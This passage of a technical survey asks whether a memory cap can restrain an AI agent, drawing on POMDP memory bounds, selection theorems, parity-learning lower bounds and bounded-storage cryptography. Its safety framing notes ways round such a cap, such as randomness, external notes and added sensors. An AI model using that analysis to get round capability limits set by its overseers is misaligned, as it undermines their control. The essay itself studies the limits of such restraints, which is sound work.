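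The tower is poor evidence that a memory cap would stop an agent in practice. It applies to pure strategies against an opponent who knows the strategy in full. If the agent can choose its moves at random, it needs no memory in any of these games where it sees everything. Chatterjee and Doyen argue that pure strategies are worth studying because practical sources of randomness are only pseudo-random, so an all-powerful opponent could predict them, but few real opponents could do so.

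### The claims that fell

Researchers had expected the set of possible states to be enough in every case. In 2007 Chatterjee and Doyen themselves, with Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin, had remarked without proof that their results for visible actions also held for hidden ones when the opponent sees everything. Gripon and Serre went further in 2009, claiming as their main result that the set is enough for almost-sure winning with hidden actions even when neither player sees everything. Exponential memory would then have been sufficient.

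Chatterjee and Doyen refuted both claims by changing a game so that the agent must take every action twice in a row or lose. An agent that draws its action at random and doesn't see which one it drew cannot be sure of repeating it, so it has to play a pure strategy. With this change, the door example disproves the 2007 remark, and the tower disproves the 2009 theorem.

### Finite memory is nearly enough, but nobody can say how much

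When an agent has no opponent and maximises a long-run average reward, then for any ε > 0 some finite-memory strategy earns within ε of the best possible average. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) proves this for every POMDP and every starting belief.

In one example, two states swap at every step and the agent observes nothing. Action a earns 1 in state 1, action b earns 1 in state 2, and otherwise the reward is 0. The agent initially assigns probability 1/4 to state 1. Both states are always possible, so a strategy that uses only the set of possible states repeats the same action and averages 1/2. An agent that remembers whether the step is odd or even can always choose the action that earns 1 in the more likely state, and it averages 3/4.

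The general proof builds on this. It starts from a good strategy that may use infinite memory, and groups the starting states by the average that this strategy earns from each. For each group, the agent tracks the set of states it could be in now if it started in that group. There are finitely many combinations of these sets. The agent divides time into long blocks, and in each block it replays a stretch of the good strategy that began from the same combination. Each block then earns nearly the same average as the good strategy.

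An agent with finite memory can retain information from long ago, not only from its most recent steps. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a POMDP in which an opening signal tells the agent which of two subsystems it has entered, and arbitrarily long stretches of later experience can look the same in both. The best achievable average reward is 5/6. An agent that remembers only its last k steps gets at most 1/2, however large k is, because it eventually forgets the opening signal.

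The theorem gives no number of memory states, and no computable formula could. Suppose there were one that took any POMDP and any ε and returned a number of memory states that is always enough. One could then list all the machines of that size, compute what each earns, and so approximate the best possible average. But Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can do this. As Fijalkow and colleagues put the result for reaching a target, no algorithm can even decide whether the best probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, given that one of the two is true. (Reaching a target becomes a long-run average if the target pays 1 at every step forever after.)

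Exponentials and towers of exponentials are computable, so for any such formula, some POMDP needs more memory than the formula allows, even for a fixed accuracy. When the goal is to reach a target, a strategy that succeeds with probability v succeeds by some step N with probability at least v − ε. Recording the first N observations is therefore enough to achieve v − ε, but no computable formula bounds N.

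A designer can compute the best that a pure strategy can achieve with any given number of memory states, but no general method can compute how much better an agent without a memory cap could do.

The uncomputable memory bounds apply to goals in which the distant future counts as much as the next step. Discounting future rewards gives a computable bound on the memory needed to get close to the best possible total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted rewards after step 459 add up to less than 1, out of a possible total of 100. An agent that acts optimally using a log of its first 459 observations, and arbitrarily after that, therefore loses less than 1. With four possible observations at each step, the log takes 918 bits.

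For some of those goals, an agent can need infinite memory even to get close to the best possible chance of success. Suppose a robot without sensors must keep taking a lift forever. After each trip, the lift comes back with probability 1/2 at each step, and if the robot moves before the lift is there, it falls down the shaft. A robot that always waits k steps falls with probability 2^−k on each trip, so it eventually falls. If it instead waits 10 steps, then 11, then 12 and so on, its total risk over all trips is below 2^−9, or about 0.2%. Every strategy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0. Chatterjee and colleagues cite cases with an even larger gap, where infinite memory succeeds with probability 1 and finite memory with probability 0. A finite machine can check whether the robot meets the lift goal, and a robot that could see the lift would need no memory to meet it.

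The memory needed has a partial limit in games where an agent that sees only part of the game faces an opponent who sees everything. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) shows that if any finite memory is enough to win such a game with probability 1 or with positive probability, then exponential memory is enough. If exponential memory is not enough, only infinite memory could help.

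### When a short window is nearly enough

All these hard cases depend on information that the agent can get at most once. If every observation gives some information about the whole hidden state, old observations soon stop mattering.

Golowich and colleagues make this precise with a condition called observability. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and the distance between the observations they predict is measured the same way. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs, the distance between their predictions is at least γ times the distance between the beliefs. (This γ is not the discount factor.) The robot's microphone gives γ = 0.6 for the two rooms. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise gives γ = 1/2.

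If the agent forgets everything older than t steps and starts its belief at that point from a uniform guess, the expected distance between its belief and the true one shrinks exponentially as t grows. In the microphone example, suppose two robots are in the kitchen and start with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 that they are there. Once both have heard four more hums than silences, their beliefs are 0.996 and 0.9996, so the difference in their starting beliefs hardly matters.

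The proof measures the gap between the true and the makeshift belief by their relative entropy, which describes how much one distribution differs from another. Moving to the next state never increases this gap. An observation reduces it, on average, by as much as the two beliefs' predictions of that observation differed, and observability guarantees that they differ somewhat. This argument alone shows only that the gap shrinks slowly. Golowich and colleagues needed a finer analysis of how the gap fluctuates to prove that it shrinks exponentially.

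The window an agent needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the number of steps and the accuracy wanted. However, the condition is demanding, because it requires at least as many possible observations as states, and different mixtures of states must look different, not just different individual states. A robot that hears once which of two rooms holds its charger, and gets no later hint, fails the condition with γ = 0.

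Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, show that a short memory window can be enough for a different reason, which is that the next state depends only weakly on the current one. They measure how much the next-state probabilities from two current states overlap under the same action, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical. If the smallest overlap across all actions and pairs of states is above 1/2, the error from using only the last N steps shrinks exponentially in N, whatever the sensors are like. With a smallest overlap of 0.8, ten steps are enough to reduce the expected error in the belief to about 0.0002.

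Golowich and colleagues object that such a condition must hold for every action, and that designers can seldom change how the world changes but can often add a sensor. However, each added sensor may shorten the history the agent needs, so a memory cap that restrains the agent today may stop restraining it after a sensor upgrade, even if its memory stays the same.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) shows that an agent can manage with little memory even where a short window fails. The paper defines a POMDP as ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the microphone example, the rule "hum means kitchen, silence means hall" gives ρ = 0.8. Even when ρ is only 0.1, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the last 69 guesses is right.

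The agent doesn't know which guess was right. If it did, it could compute its belief from that moment on and ignore everything earlier. Instead it keeps the recent actions, observations and guesses and, for each step, the probability that the latest correct guess happened then. This summary is compact and easy to update, although its probabilities can depend on the whole history. Dobson and colleagues also give a decodable POMDP in which forgetting an old belief takes time proportional to the number of states, so a short window isn't enough.

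Every POMDP with S states is decodable with ρ = 1/S by random guessing, so the size of ρ matters, not decodability alone. At ρ = 1/S, the method is no better than rounding beliefs to a grid. The best ρ is easy to compute, but computing the best γ for observability is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it.

### Where the answer is computable

Since 2025 researchers have also found classes of POMDPs to which the undecidability results don't apply. In a revealing POMDP, every state has some chance of producing an observation that identifies the state with certainty. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies parity objectives in this class. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) lists the questions that are decidable for the class, including whether an agent can achieve a reachability or parity objective almost surely, and what the highest probability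 of achieving one is.

In the lift example, an occasional signal can remove the robot's need for memory. Suppose the robot has a lamp that lights up one step in a hundred while the lift is there, and never otherwise. If the robot moves only when the lamp is lit, it keeps taking the lift forever with probability 1.

Fijalkow and colleagues found another such class in February 2026. A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once the agent knows the state, it knows it forever, and the number of possible states never grows. The class covers an agent that sees its surroundings but doesn't know which of several sets of rules governs them, provided it starts with a probability for each. It also covers a well-known test problem in which an agent listens at two doors to learn which hides a tiger, and the game ends when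 it opens one.

For this class, they give an algorithm that approximates the best probability of reaching a target to any desired accuracy. The idea is that an agent staying long enough in one part of the POMDP either learns the hidden state, except for differences that its observations there can never reveal, or can hold only finitely many different beliefs.

Such an algorithm also makes the memory requirement computable. Once one knows the best achievable probability to within ε, one can try all machines with one memory state, then all with two, and so on, until a machine comes close enough. This search always ends, because some finite machine is close enough. In a general POMDP one can run the same search, but without knowing the best achievable probability, one cannot tell when to stop.

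## What good performance reveals about an agent's memory

Most lower bounds on memory come from worlds that theorists designed to be hard. Selection theorems instead take any agent that performs well and derive what it must contain. The name reflects the idea that training or evolution, by selecting for performance, also selects for whatever performance requires. Because these theorems assume so little about how the agent works, they are the most general support for the view that limiting memory rules out a great deal, but the amounts of memory they show to be necessary are small.

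### From regulators to beliefs

The oldest result of this kind is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). It concerns a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, and the system it regulates, such as the aircraft nearby. The regulator's action and the system's state together determine an outcome, and the regulator succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest successful regulator always takes the same action in the same state. A successful regulator's actions in a given state must all lead to the same outcome, because otherwise it could reduce the entropy by choosing the actions that lead to the more common outcome more often. It can therefore drop all but one of those actions.

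They call such a regulator a model of the system because its action is a function of the system's state. But that function may be constant, so a robot that keeps a door shut by always leaning on it would count as a model of the flat. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state, so the regulator needs no memory.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repairs both faults by giving the regulator information in two rounds. In the first round, the regulator receives data about the system and stores a summary. In the second, it learns which of several "games" it is playing, meaning how its choice will be scored, and then chooses using the summary and the second-round information. Suppose that whenever two sets of first-round data support different beliefs about the system, at least one game calls for different choices. An optimal regulator must then store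 different summaries for them, just as an agent must distinguish two histories that call for different moves. If it also stores as little as possible, its summary is equivalent to its belief about the system.

For example, suppose the robot listens for the fridge ten times before someone asks it a question. It may have heard anything from zero to ten hums, which gives eleven possible beliefs about whether it is in the kitchen. The robot needs only two memory states if the question is always which room is more likely, but it needs eleven if the question can be a bet at any odds.

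### World models in the fixed rule

Wentworth's result applies only to regulators that are exactly optimal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow for agents that make mistakes. Their agent sees the full state of a finite world in which it can get from any state to any other. It accepts goals as instructions, and each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. At every goal, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out the probability P of each possible transition with an error of at most

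√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a questioner tells the robot to try to leave the slippery hall a hundred times, and to commit with its first action either to "at most k attempts succeed" or to "more than k succeed". A competent robot commits to the likelier alternative. As the questioner raises k, the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about the typical number of successes, which gives an estimate of P. With P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate's error is at most 0.045.

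Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average error in the reconstructed probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest sequence of subgoals that the agent could handle with an average regret of 4%.

This theorem is about knowledge, and it demands almost no run-time memory. The probabilities are built into the fixed rule that turns states and goals into actions. Once the robot has committed itself, it does best to keep returning to the hall and trying to leave, which it can do without remembering anything except that its first move is over. (Whether the robot uses its knowledge to plan is another matter, which Richens and colleagues leave open.)

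Hiding the state doesn't by itself change this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make random choices and to worlds with hidden states, provided δ is below 1/2. This limit is necessary for the method because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half the best possible probability, even though its choices reveal nothing.

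The extension covers even an agent that observes nothing. Cifuentes explains that the goals concern the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. There is also no time limit, so after its first action a blind agent can do no better than wander at random, and it will eventually make all the attempts. That first action, which again comes from the fixed rule, shows everything the agent knows about the world. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world.

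Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough. A questioner can offer a choice between only two sequences, such as "r successes in a row" and "s failures in a row". If the agent makes no random choices, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

### A fork with hidden rules

A theorem can show that an agent needs run-time memory only if the agent has to learn something after it starts running. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) let the agent see the state of the world but not its rules. The rules are one of several possible sets, called domains, and the domain stays the same throughout an episode.

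In the test world ForkWorld, a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down, and the agent is told which end to reach. The "up" and "down" controls work normally in one domain and are swapped in the other. The fork looks the same in both domains, but reaching the same end requires opposite controls.

The general theorem compares two domains, A and B, and makes two assumptions about them:

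- **A shared bottleneck.** In each domain, every policy with low enough regret is in the same state, the bottleneck, at a certain time with probability at least ρ. The times t_A and t_B may differ, but neither is later than T.
- **Disjoint good actions.** Each domain has a set of good actions at the bottleneck, and no action is in both sets. In each domain, every good action is worth at least Δ more than every other action, assuming the best possible play afterwards.

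The agent discounts future rewards by γ per step. Its regret in a domain is how much less it earns, measured from the start, than the best policy for that domain. Suppose its regret is at most ε in both domains. Yamin and colleagues prove that if

ε < ½ · ρ · γ^T · Δ,

then the agent's memory at the bottleneck must have a different probability distribution in each domain. The total-variation distance between the two distributions is at least

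1 − ε / (ρ γ^(t_A) Δ) − ε / (ρ γ^(t_B) Δ).

Total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no memory state can occur in both domains.

In the proof, a bad action at the bottleneck loses at least Δ, discounting multiplies this loss by γ^t, and the agent is at the bottleneck with probability at least ρ. An agent with regret ε can therefore take a bad action there with probability at most ε / (ρ γ^t Δ). So it usually takes one of A's good actions in domain A and seldom takes any of them in domain B. Since the agent uses the same rule to turn memory into actions in both domains, this difference in behaviour must come from a difference in memory.

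If ρ = 1, γ = 0.99, the value gap is 1 and the bottleneck is at step 100 in both domains, then 0.99^100 is about 0.37 and the threshold is about 0.18. An agent with a regret of 0.05 takes a bad action at the bottleneck at most 13.7% of the time in each domain, so the distance between its memory distributions in the two domains is at least 1 − 2 × 0.137, or about 0.73. If the domains were equally likely, an observer who knew both distributions and saw only the agent's memory state could tell which domain it was in at least 86% of the time.

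Yamin and colleagues don't assume that the agent computes beliefs or has a correct list of the possible domains. "Memory" here means anything the agent derives from its history, including the number of steps taken. If the agent reaches the bottleneck at different times in the two domains, counting steps may be enough to tell them apart.

### What the ForkWorld agents stored

Yamin and colleagues trained six kinds of agent in ForkWorld for 5,000 episodes each and repeated the training eight times. They then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the domain from an agent's internal activity when the agent returned to the fork after trying an arm (chance accuracy is 0.5).

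| Agent | Success rate | Classifier's accuracy on later visits |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, sees states and its own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No memory, but told the domain | 1.00 | – |
| Recurrent network, told the domain | 0.78 | – |

The gap between 0.19 and 0.88 overstates the value of memory. A memoryless agent that always commits to one arm succeeds half the time, because that arm is right in one of the two domains. Yamin and colleagues explain that the trained agent did worse because the two domains gave it contradictory training signals at the fork, where it often failed to commit to an arm before time ran out. Memory probably doesn't explain the recurrent networks' shortfall either, since a recurrent network that was given the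 domain did no better than 0.78.

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier's accuracy was 0.48 for all four agents that hadn't been told the domain. Nothing in the corridor distinguishes the domains, so none of these agents could have known which control to use. By the theorem, every such agent must lose at least the threshold in one of the domains. In ForkWorld this loss is small, because an agent can undo a wrong first step in two moves, which lowers its reward by about 0.04 out of 1. The experiment therefore shows that successful agents remember the domain once they have discovered it, but it doesn't test the bound itself. The small loss also helps explain why three observations were enough. An agent can step into an arm and back and still have the result in its window, and if it later forgets, it can try again with little loss of reward.

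According to a second theorem in the same paper, if an agent's memory is enough to predict the values of a suitable family of one-step test goals, it is also enough to estimate the domain's rules, in the form of the probability of each next state. In ForkWorld, a decoder using the memory of the recurrent network that saw only states predicted the next square from the fork with an error rate of 0.17, compared with 0.46 for always guessing the most common square. For the memoryless agent, the decoder did no better than that guess. The theorem is limited because it assumes that the memory is enough to predict the test goals' values, instead of deriving this from good performance.

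### A limit on capability

Someone who wants to restrain an agent can use the first theorem in reverse. If the agent's memory at the bottleneck is the same in both domains, the agent must lose at least ½ · ρ · γ^T · Δ in one of them, which is 0.18 in the worked example. This is because an agent with the same memory has the same chance of taking one of A's good actions in both domains, and the same chance of taking one of B's. These two chances cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one is no higher than a half. Tossing a coin at the bottleneck spreads the loss evenly between the domains, but no method can bring the larger loss below that amount.

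This limit assumes that the agent can't avoid the bottleneck without a large loss in performance. If a detour lowers performance by only 0.02, an agent without memory can take it and lose only that much.

A poor memory reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. If the distance between the memory distributions is d, the agent loses at least (1 − d) times the threshold in one domain. The argument also extends to k domains whose sets of good actions don't overlap. An agent with M memory states, where M is less than k, can take the right action in at most M/k of the cases on average, so in some domain it loses at least (1 − M/k) · ρ · γ^T · Δ. With eight domains, one bit of memory and the other values from the worked example, this loss is at least 0.27.

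The limit holds for any architecture and training method, which makes it attractive as a safety guarantee, but it doesn't determine in which domains the agent will do badly. An agent in ForkWorld that always acts as though the controls were normal loses nothing when they are normal. A designer who fears what the agent might do in one domain therefore isn't protected by its failure in another.

### Competence as a series of bets

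Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches similar conclusions without a bottleneck, by treating predictions as bets. The agent bets for or against an event, and it wins if it is right. Suppose the event has a probability of 1/2 + m or 1/2 − m, so that m measures how far the bet is from a coin toss. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, is exactly

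w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

For an event with a probability of 0.8, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w, where w is the fraction of the time the agent bets the wrong way. If that fraction is a fifth, the agent wins with probability 0.68, which is 15% below 0.8, so its regret is 0.15. Conversely, an agent with low regret must make the better bet nearly every time, except when the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

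For worlds with hidden states, each bet concerns what the agent will observe if it carries out a given series of actions. Nayebi considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation. For some pairs, there is a bet on which the histories call for opposite answers, both by a margin of at least m. An agent whose memory merges the two histories gives the same answer after both, so it bets the wrong way half the time on average. If q is the probability that a randomly drawn pair and bet are of this kind and the agent's memory merges the pair, its average regret is at least

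q · ½ · 4m / (1 + 2m).

For instance, the robot's floor sensor shows tiles after two histories, but the robot is in the kitchen after one and in the hall after the other. If it stays and listens, it will hear the fridge with probability 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.2 in the hall, so m is 0.3. If a tenth of all draws are of this kind and the robot merges every such pair, its average regret is at least 0.0375. A robot with an average regret of 0.02 can merge such pairs in at most about 5% of draws.

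The theorem requires good performance only on average, which suits trained agents better than requiring them to do well at every goal. It also allows the agent to make random choices. One corollary covers agents that face shifting regimes, where different regimes call for opposite bets on the same question. Such an agent's memory must keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares this result to how moods influence many kinds of behaviour at once.

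How finely an agent's memory must distinguish histories depends on the bets it faces. At even odds, an agent that thinks an event 60% likely and one that thinks it 90% likely both bet on it. Nayebi proves that perfect answers to all even-odds bets don't in general reveal an agent's predictions.

The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, repeating the choice for K evenly spaced chances. The share of choices in which the agent bets on the event estimates the event's probability. If the average regret is δ, the estimate's mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With no regret, ten lotteries keep the root-mean-square error to at most 0.05, while one lottery only bounds the mean squared error by 1/4, the same bound as for guessing 1/2 every time.

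For the same reason, one-step goals don't force an agent to have a world model. In Nayebi's version of the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the error in the reconstructed probabilities is roughly 1/√n plus a multiple of the average regret, which guarantees nothing when n is 1. If the robot has only one attempt to leave the hall, the only useful bet is on whether that attempt will succeed, and "yes" is the better bet whether the chance is 51% or 99%. With a hundred attempts, a bet on whether more than seventy will succeed separates these cases. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at all goals it must achieve with its next move while its choices put no limits on any transition probability.

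### How much memory this forces

When regret is zero, the bound of Yamin and colleagues puts the distance between the memory distributions at 1, so no memory state can occur at the bottleneck in both domains. With k domains whose sets of good actions don't overlap, the agent therefore needs at least k memory states there, or log2 k bits. It needs no more than that to remember which domain it is in, because the fixed rule can contain everything about how to act in each domain. For example, twenty independent yes-or-no facts make about a million domains, but the agent needs only twenty bits, one per fact.

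An agent may need more memory to find out which domain it is in than to store the answer. The robot with the microphone, for example, keeps a running count while it listens but needs only one bit afterwards. The theorem covers only what must be in memory at the bottleneck.

Discounting weakens the bound further. If the bottleneck in the worked example comes at step 500 instead of step 100, the threshold falls from 0.18 to about 0.003. An agent that forgets the domain by then could still have a regret of only 0.01, so a good overall score is poor evidence that it remembers the domain that long.

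All these bounds depend on which goals someone has tested. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish two histories if none of the tested goals requires telling them apart. The bounds also allow an agent to store more than its goals require. If the robot answers well whenever someone asks which room is more likely, it must have kept at least one bit about the hums, but it may have kept the exact count or the whole recording.

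## Tasks that provably fail with too little memory

The selection theorems show that a capable agent must store a few bits about its situation. Learning theory and cryptography have larger lower bounds on memory. In some tasks, an agent with less than a certain amount of memory either fails or takes impractically long, and the proofs don't rely on unproved conjectures. These are the clearest cases in which a memory limit removes an ability.

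### Learning a hidden parity rule

Suppose a panel has n switches and a lamp. Some of the switches are connected to the lamp, which is on exactly when an odd number of the connected switches are on. At each step, every switch moves to a random position, and the agent sees the positions and whether the lamp is on. The agent has to work out which switches are connected.

This problem is called parity learning. The secret is a random string x of n bits, with a 1 for every connected switch. Each sample is a pair (a, b), where a is the switch setting, another random string of n bits, and b is the sum of the products aᵢxᵢ, modulo 2. If x is 101, the setting 110 gives b = 1 because one connected switch is on, and 111 gives b = 0 because two are.

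Gaussian elimination can find x. Each sample is an equation in n unknowns, and adding two equations modulo 2 cancels any unknown that appears in both. Determining x takes n independent equations, and n + 10 random samples include n independent ones with probability greater than 99.9%. Storing these equations takes about n² bits.

The other way is to guess and check. The agent keeps one candidate for x and tests it on new samples. A wrong candidate mispredicts the lamp half the time, so it lasts two samples on average. This takes little more than n bits of memory, but there are 2^n candidates to try.

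With a thousand switches, elimination needs about a million bits (125 kilobytes) and a thousand samples, while guessing needs about a thousand bits and more samples than anyone could ever collect. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that no compromise between the two, such as 10,000 bits and a million samples, is possible. For n switches and any constant c below 1/20, there is an α above 0 such that a learner with at most cn² bits of memory and at most 2^(αn) samples finds x with a probability of only about 2^(−αn). *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey, gives the theorem with explicit constants, under which a learner with fewer than n²/25 bits needs at least 2^(n/25) samples. With a thousand switches, a learner with fewer than 40,000 bits therefore needs at least about a trillion samples, although the answer is only a thousand bits long.

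### Why the learner gets stuck

Raz's argument is easiest to follow for learners that store only equations. It concerns the probability that such a learner reaches a given memory state holding n/5 independent equations.

The learner starts with no equations and has to pick up everything the target state contains. A sample brings it closer only if the new switch setting is a combination of settings it already stores and settings in the target. While the learner stores at most n/5 equations, at most 2^(2n/5) of the 2^n possible settings are such combinations, so each sample brings it closer with probability at most 2^(−3n/5). This has to happen n/5 times, so the probability that it happens at any given choice of n/5 samples is at most 2^(−3n²/25).

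A learner with S bits has only 2^S memory states. If S is a small enough multiple of n², the chances of reaching each state that holds so many equations add up to a negligible total. More samples raise that total, but the learner needs exponentially many to make it more than negligible.

Most of Raz's proof deals with learners that store something other than equations. He shows that an equation-storing learner can imitate any of them by using extra memory proportional to n². The proof still works with this extra memory because the threshold is also proportional to n².

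The theorem puts no limit on the learner's fixed rule or on how much it calculates between samples. The rule may also differ from step to step, which amounts to a free clock. Coin tosses don't help either, because a learner that tosses coins is a random mixture of learners that don't, and the bound holds for each of those on average over x. So two of the substitutes that the third view relies on fail here. (Writing the samples down somewhere would work, but then the notes are memory that the cap has missed.)

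### Beyond parities

The proof relies on little that is specific to parities. Lyu, Tal and colleagues (2023) describe the general condition in *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* as having many possible rules, nearly any two of which agree on about half of all inputs. A random sample then splits the remaining candidate rules almost evenly, whatever the learner has stored. Researchers have used this to prove similar bounds for decision trees, low-degree polynomials, rules that depend on only a few inputs, and parities with noisy answers. The bound for parities also holds if the learner has a small quantum memory in addition to its ordinary one.

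Raz's learner sees each sample once. Lyu and colleagues proved that a learner that goes through the same samples any fixed number of times still needs either memory of order n² or exponentially many samples. For q passes, the memory bound in their general theorem is n² divided by a multiple of 100^(3^q). With three passes, 100^(3^q) is already 10^54, so the theorem gives no usable guarantee for a problem of realistic size. They also found an algorithm that uses q passes to reduce the memory to the order of n²/log q. With n^(O(log n)) passes, memory proportional to n is enough.

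More ordinary learning tasks have milder bounds. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, study problems where each example has d bits and the best classifier takes κ bits to write down. For several natural problems of this kind, a learner that uses close to the minimum number of examples, about κ, needs about dκ bits of memory, roughly enough to store them all. With N examples, the bound falls to about dκ²/N, so ten times as many examples cuts it to a tenth. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems*, extended this to L passes over the data, with a bound of about dκ²/(NL). A memory cap in this range slows learning but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

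In one optimization problem, an agent searches a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions for a hidden region that contains a ball of radius ε. After each wrong guess, it learns a plane that has the whole region on one side. Cutting-plane methods combine these planes and need about d·ln(1/ε) guesses, but they use about d²·ln(1/ε) bits of memory. Gradient descent stores only a few vectors, about d·ln(1/ε) bits, but needs about 1/ε² guesses. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, cutting-plane methods need about 700 guesses and 70,000 bits, while gradient descent needs a million guesses and 700 bits.

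When ε is above 1/√d, gradient descent is as fast as any method, so extra memory doesn't help. For extremely small ε, Yu and Blanchard (2026) proved the first lower bound that depends on memory, in *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems*. They showed that an agent limited to the memory gradient descent uses must make at least (d·ln(1/ε)) raised to a power of about d^(1/8) guesses in the worst case. Known low-memory methods have an exponent of order d, so the minimum number of guesses lies somewhere between the two.

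### Security that rests on a memory cap

Raz's theorem also gives a cipher. Two people share a secret key x of n bits. To send one bit, they take a public random string a, compute b from a and x as in parity learning, and flip the message bit if b is 1. An eavesdropper who learns all the earlier messages still has only parity samples. With less than n²/25 bits of memory, she cannot find the key or read the next message until the two people have used the key exponentially many times. By that formula, a key of about 45 million bits, small enough to store on a phone, would keep out an eavesdropper with ten terabytes of memory.

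Cryptographers had been designing such schemes since 1990, when Ueli Maurer proposed the bounded storage model. Most ciphers in use rely on an unproved assumption that some calculation is too hard for the attacker. In Maurer's model the attacker can calculate without limit and only her storage is bounded. Dziembowski and Maurer (2004), in *Optimal Randomizer Efficiency in the Bounded-Storage Model*, set it out for two parties, Alice and Bob, and an eavesdropper, Eve. A very long random string R goes past all three, for instance from a satellite. Alice and Bob use a short shared key to pick out bits of R, which they combine into a much longer key. The security proof needs these assumptions:

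- Eve keeps at most s bits of information about R, though she may process all of R to decide what to keep.
- R is longer than s bits and random enough that no summary of s bits captures it.
- Once R has gone past, Eve cannot get at it again.
- Alice and Bob chose their short key at random beforehand, and Eve does not know it while R is going past.

Dziembowski and Maurer give an example in which Eve can store a petabit (10^15 bits). Alice and Bob share a 6,000-bit key and listen for about a day and a half to a source that emits 100 gigabits per second. They end up with a ten-gigabit key about which Eve knows essentially nothing. Each bit of the new key combines 125 bits scattered across the source's output, R. If Eve recorded 8% of R, which is all she has room for, the probability that she held all 125 bits for a given key bit would be about 10^(−137). The difficult part of the proof covers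 the case where Eve stores some function of R instead of raw bits.

Eve gains nothing by stealing the short key or buying a larger disk afterwards, because R is gone. Aumann, Ding and Rabin developed their scheme in *Everlasting security in the bounded storage model* to provide this protection, since better hardware or code-breaking may one day expose old messages whose secrecy relies on hard calculations.

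Alice and Bob don't even need a shared key. Dodis, Quach and Wichs (2023) showed in *Speak Much, Remember Little* that two parties with n bits of memory each can agree on a secret over a public channel even if the eavesdropper's memory, m bits, is exponentially larger than n. Earlier protocols worked only when m was at most of order n². To handle larger m, the new protocol uses about m/n² rounds, each with a stream too long for the eavesdropper to store. Dodis and colleagues also prove that the number of rounds must grow with m.

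So there is a precedent for a guarantee based on a memory cap, but it depends on two strict conditions. The cap must cover everything Eve can store anywhere, including on any disk she can borrow. Alice and Bob must also control what she has to remember, and they choose something random and too long for her to store. Someone who caps an agent's memory and then gives it tasks set by others meets neither condition. The guarantee is also narrow, because it protects one secret and leaves Eve free to do anything that doesn't require knowing it.

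### Two games with small rules

In the card game Memory, n pairs of picture cards lie face down, and a player turns over two at a time, removing them if they match. A single player with perfect memory needs about 1.61 moves per pair, or roughly 3,200 card flips for a thousand pairs. In *Time-Space Tradeoffs for the Memory Game*, Chakrabarti and Chen (2017) proved that a player with S bits of memory needs at least on the order of n^(3/2)/√S flips.

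The formula comes from dividing the game into stages of about √(nS) flips. In a stage this short, the player is very unlikely to turn up both cards of more than S pairs. The player must remember any further matches from earlier stages or guess them, and S bits of memory help only about as much as S lucky guesses. A stage therefore yields at most about 2S pairs, so the game takes at least n/(2S) stages. Multiplying the number of stages by the flips in each gives the bound.

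A simple strategy is to memorise as many cards as will fit, turn over all the later ones to find their partners, and then repeat with the next batch. A player who can hold ten cards clears a thousand pairs this way in about 200,000 flips. For n pairs and a memory of size S, the number of flips is of order n²/S, apart from a logarithmic factor. Chakrabarti and Chen conjecture that no strategy does much better, and they proved this for deterministic players who can only check whether two cards match. Limited memory makes the game longer, but the player can still finish it because they can always turn a card over again.

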